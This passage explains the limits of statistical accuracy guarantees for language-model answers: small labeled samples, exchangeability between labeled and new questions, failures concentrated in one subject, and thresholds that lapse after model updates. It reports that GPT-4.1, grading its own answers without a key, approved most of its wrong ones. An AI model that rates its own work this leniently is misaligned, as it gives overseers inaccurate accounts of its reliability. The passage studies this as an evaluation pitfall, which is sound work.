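With 500 labels, the lower bound is about 2 to 3 points below the estimate, but with 82 the gap is more than 8 points. The guarantee for sets of answers also becomes less dependable with few labels, because the 90% success rate is an average over all the samples a researcher might have drawn. Mouzouni calculates that, for a similar but continuous score, a sample of 50 questions has about an 11% chance of producing a threshold that succeeds on less than 85% of new questions.

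A language model's verdicts can be an unreliable substitute for labels when checking the sample. Mouzouni asked GPT-4.1 to grade answers without a key. It approved 96.2% of its own MMLU answers, of which 78.8% were right, and it accepted 86% of the wrong ones. On movie recommendations, its approval rate (73.6%) was close to the true accuracy (75.2%), but this was a coincidence, since its verdicts matched the key on just 60% of the questions. Taking a majority of up to 20 verdicts barely changed the approval rate. A model that grades its own answers probably shares many of the misconceptions behind them, so it tends to miss the errors those misconceptions cause.

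The guarantee also requires the new questions to resemble the labeled ones. Formally, the two sets must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. This holds if both are drawn at random from the same stream of user requests. It fails if the researcher picked the labeled questions because they were difficult, or took them from a public benchmark while users ask about something else. Researchers can correct for a known difference by reweighting the labeled questions, for example by giving legal questions more weight if they are twice as common among user requests as in the labeled sample.

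Even with a perfect sample, the 90% applies to all questions together. The failures could all fall in one subject, and a user who asks only about that subject would see a failure rate far above 10%. After a model update, the old threshold no longer applies, because the agent's answers may have changed. The answer key can be reused, but the runs have to be repeated and a reviewer has to judge any new answers.
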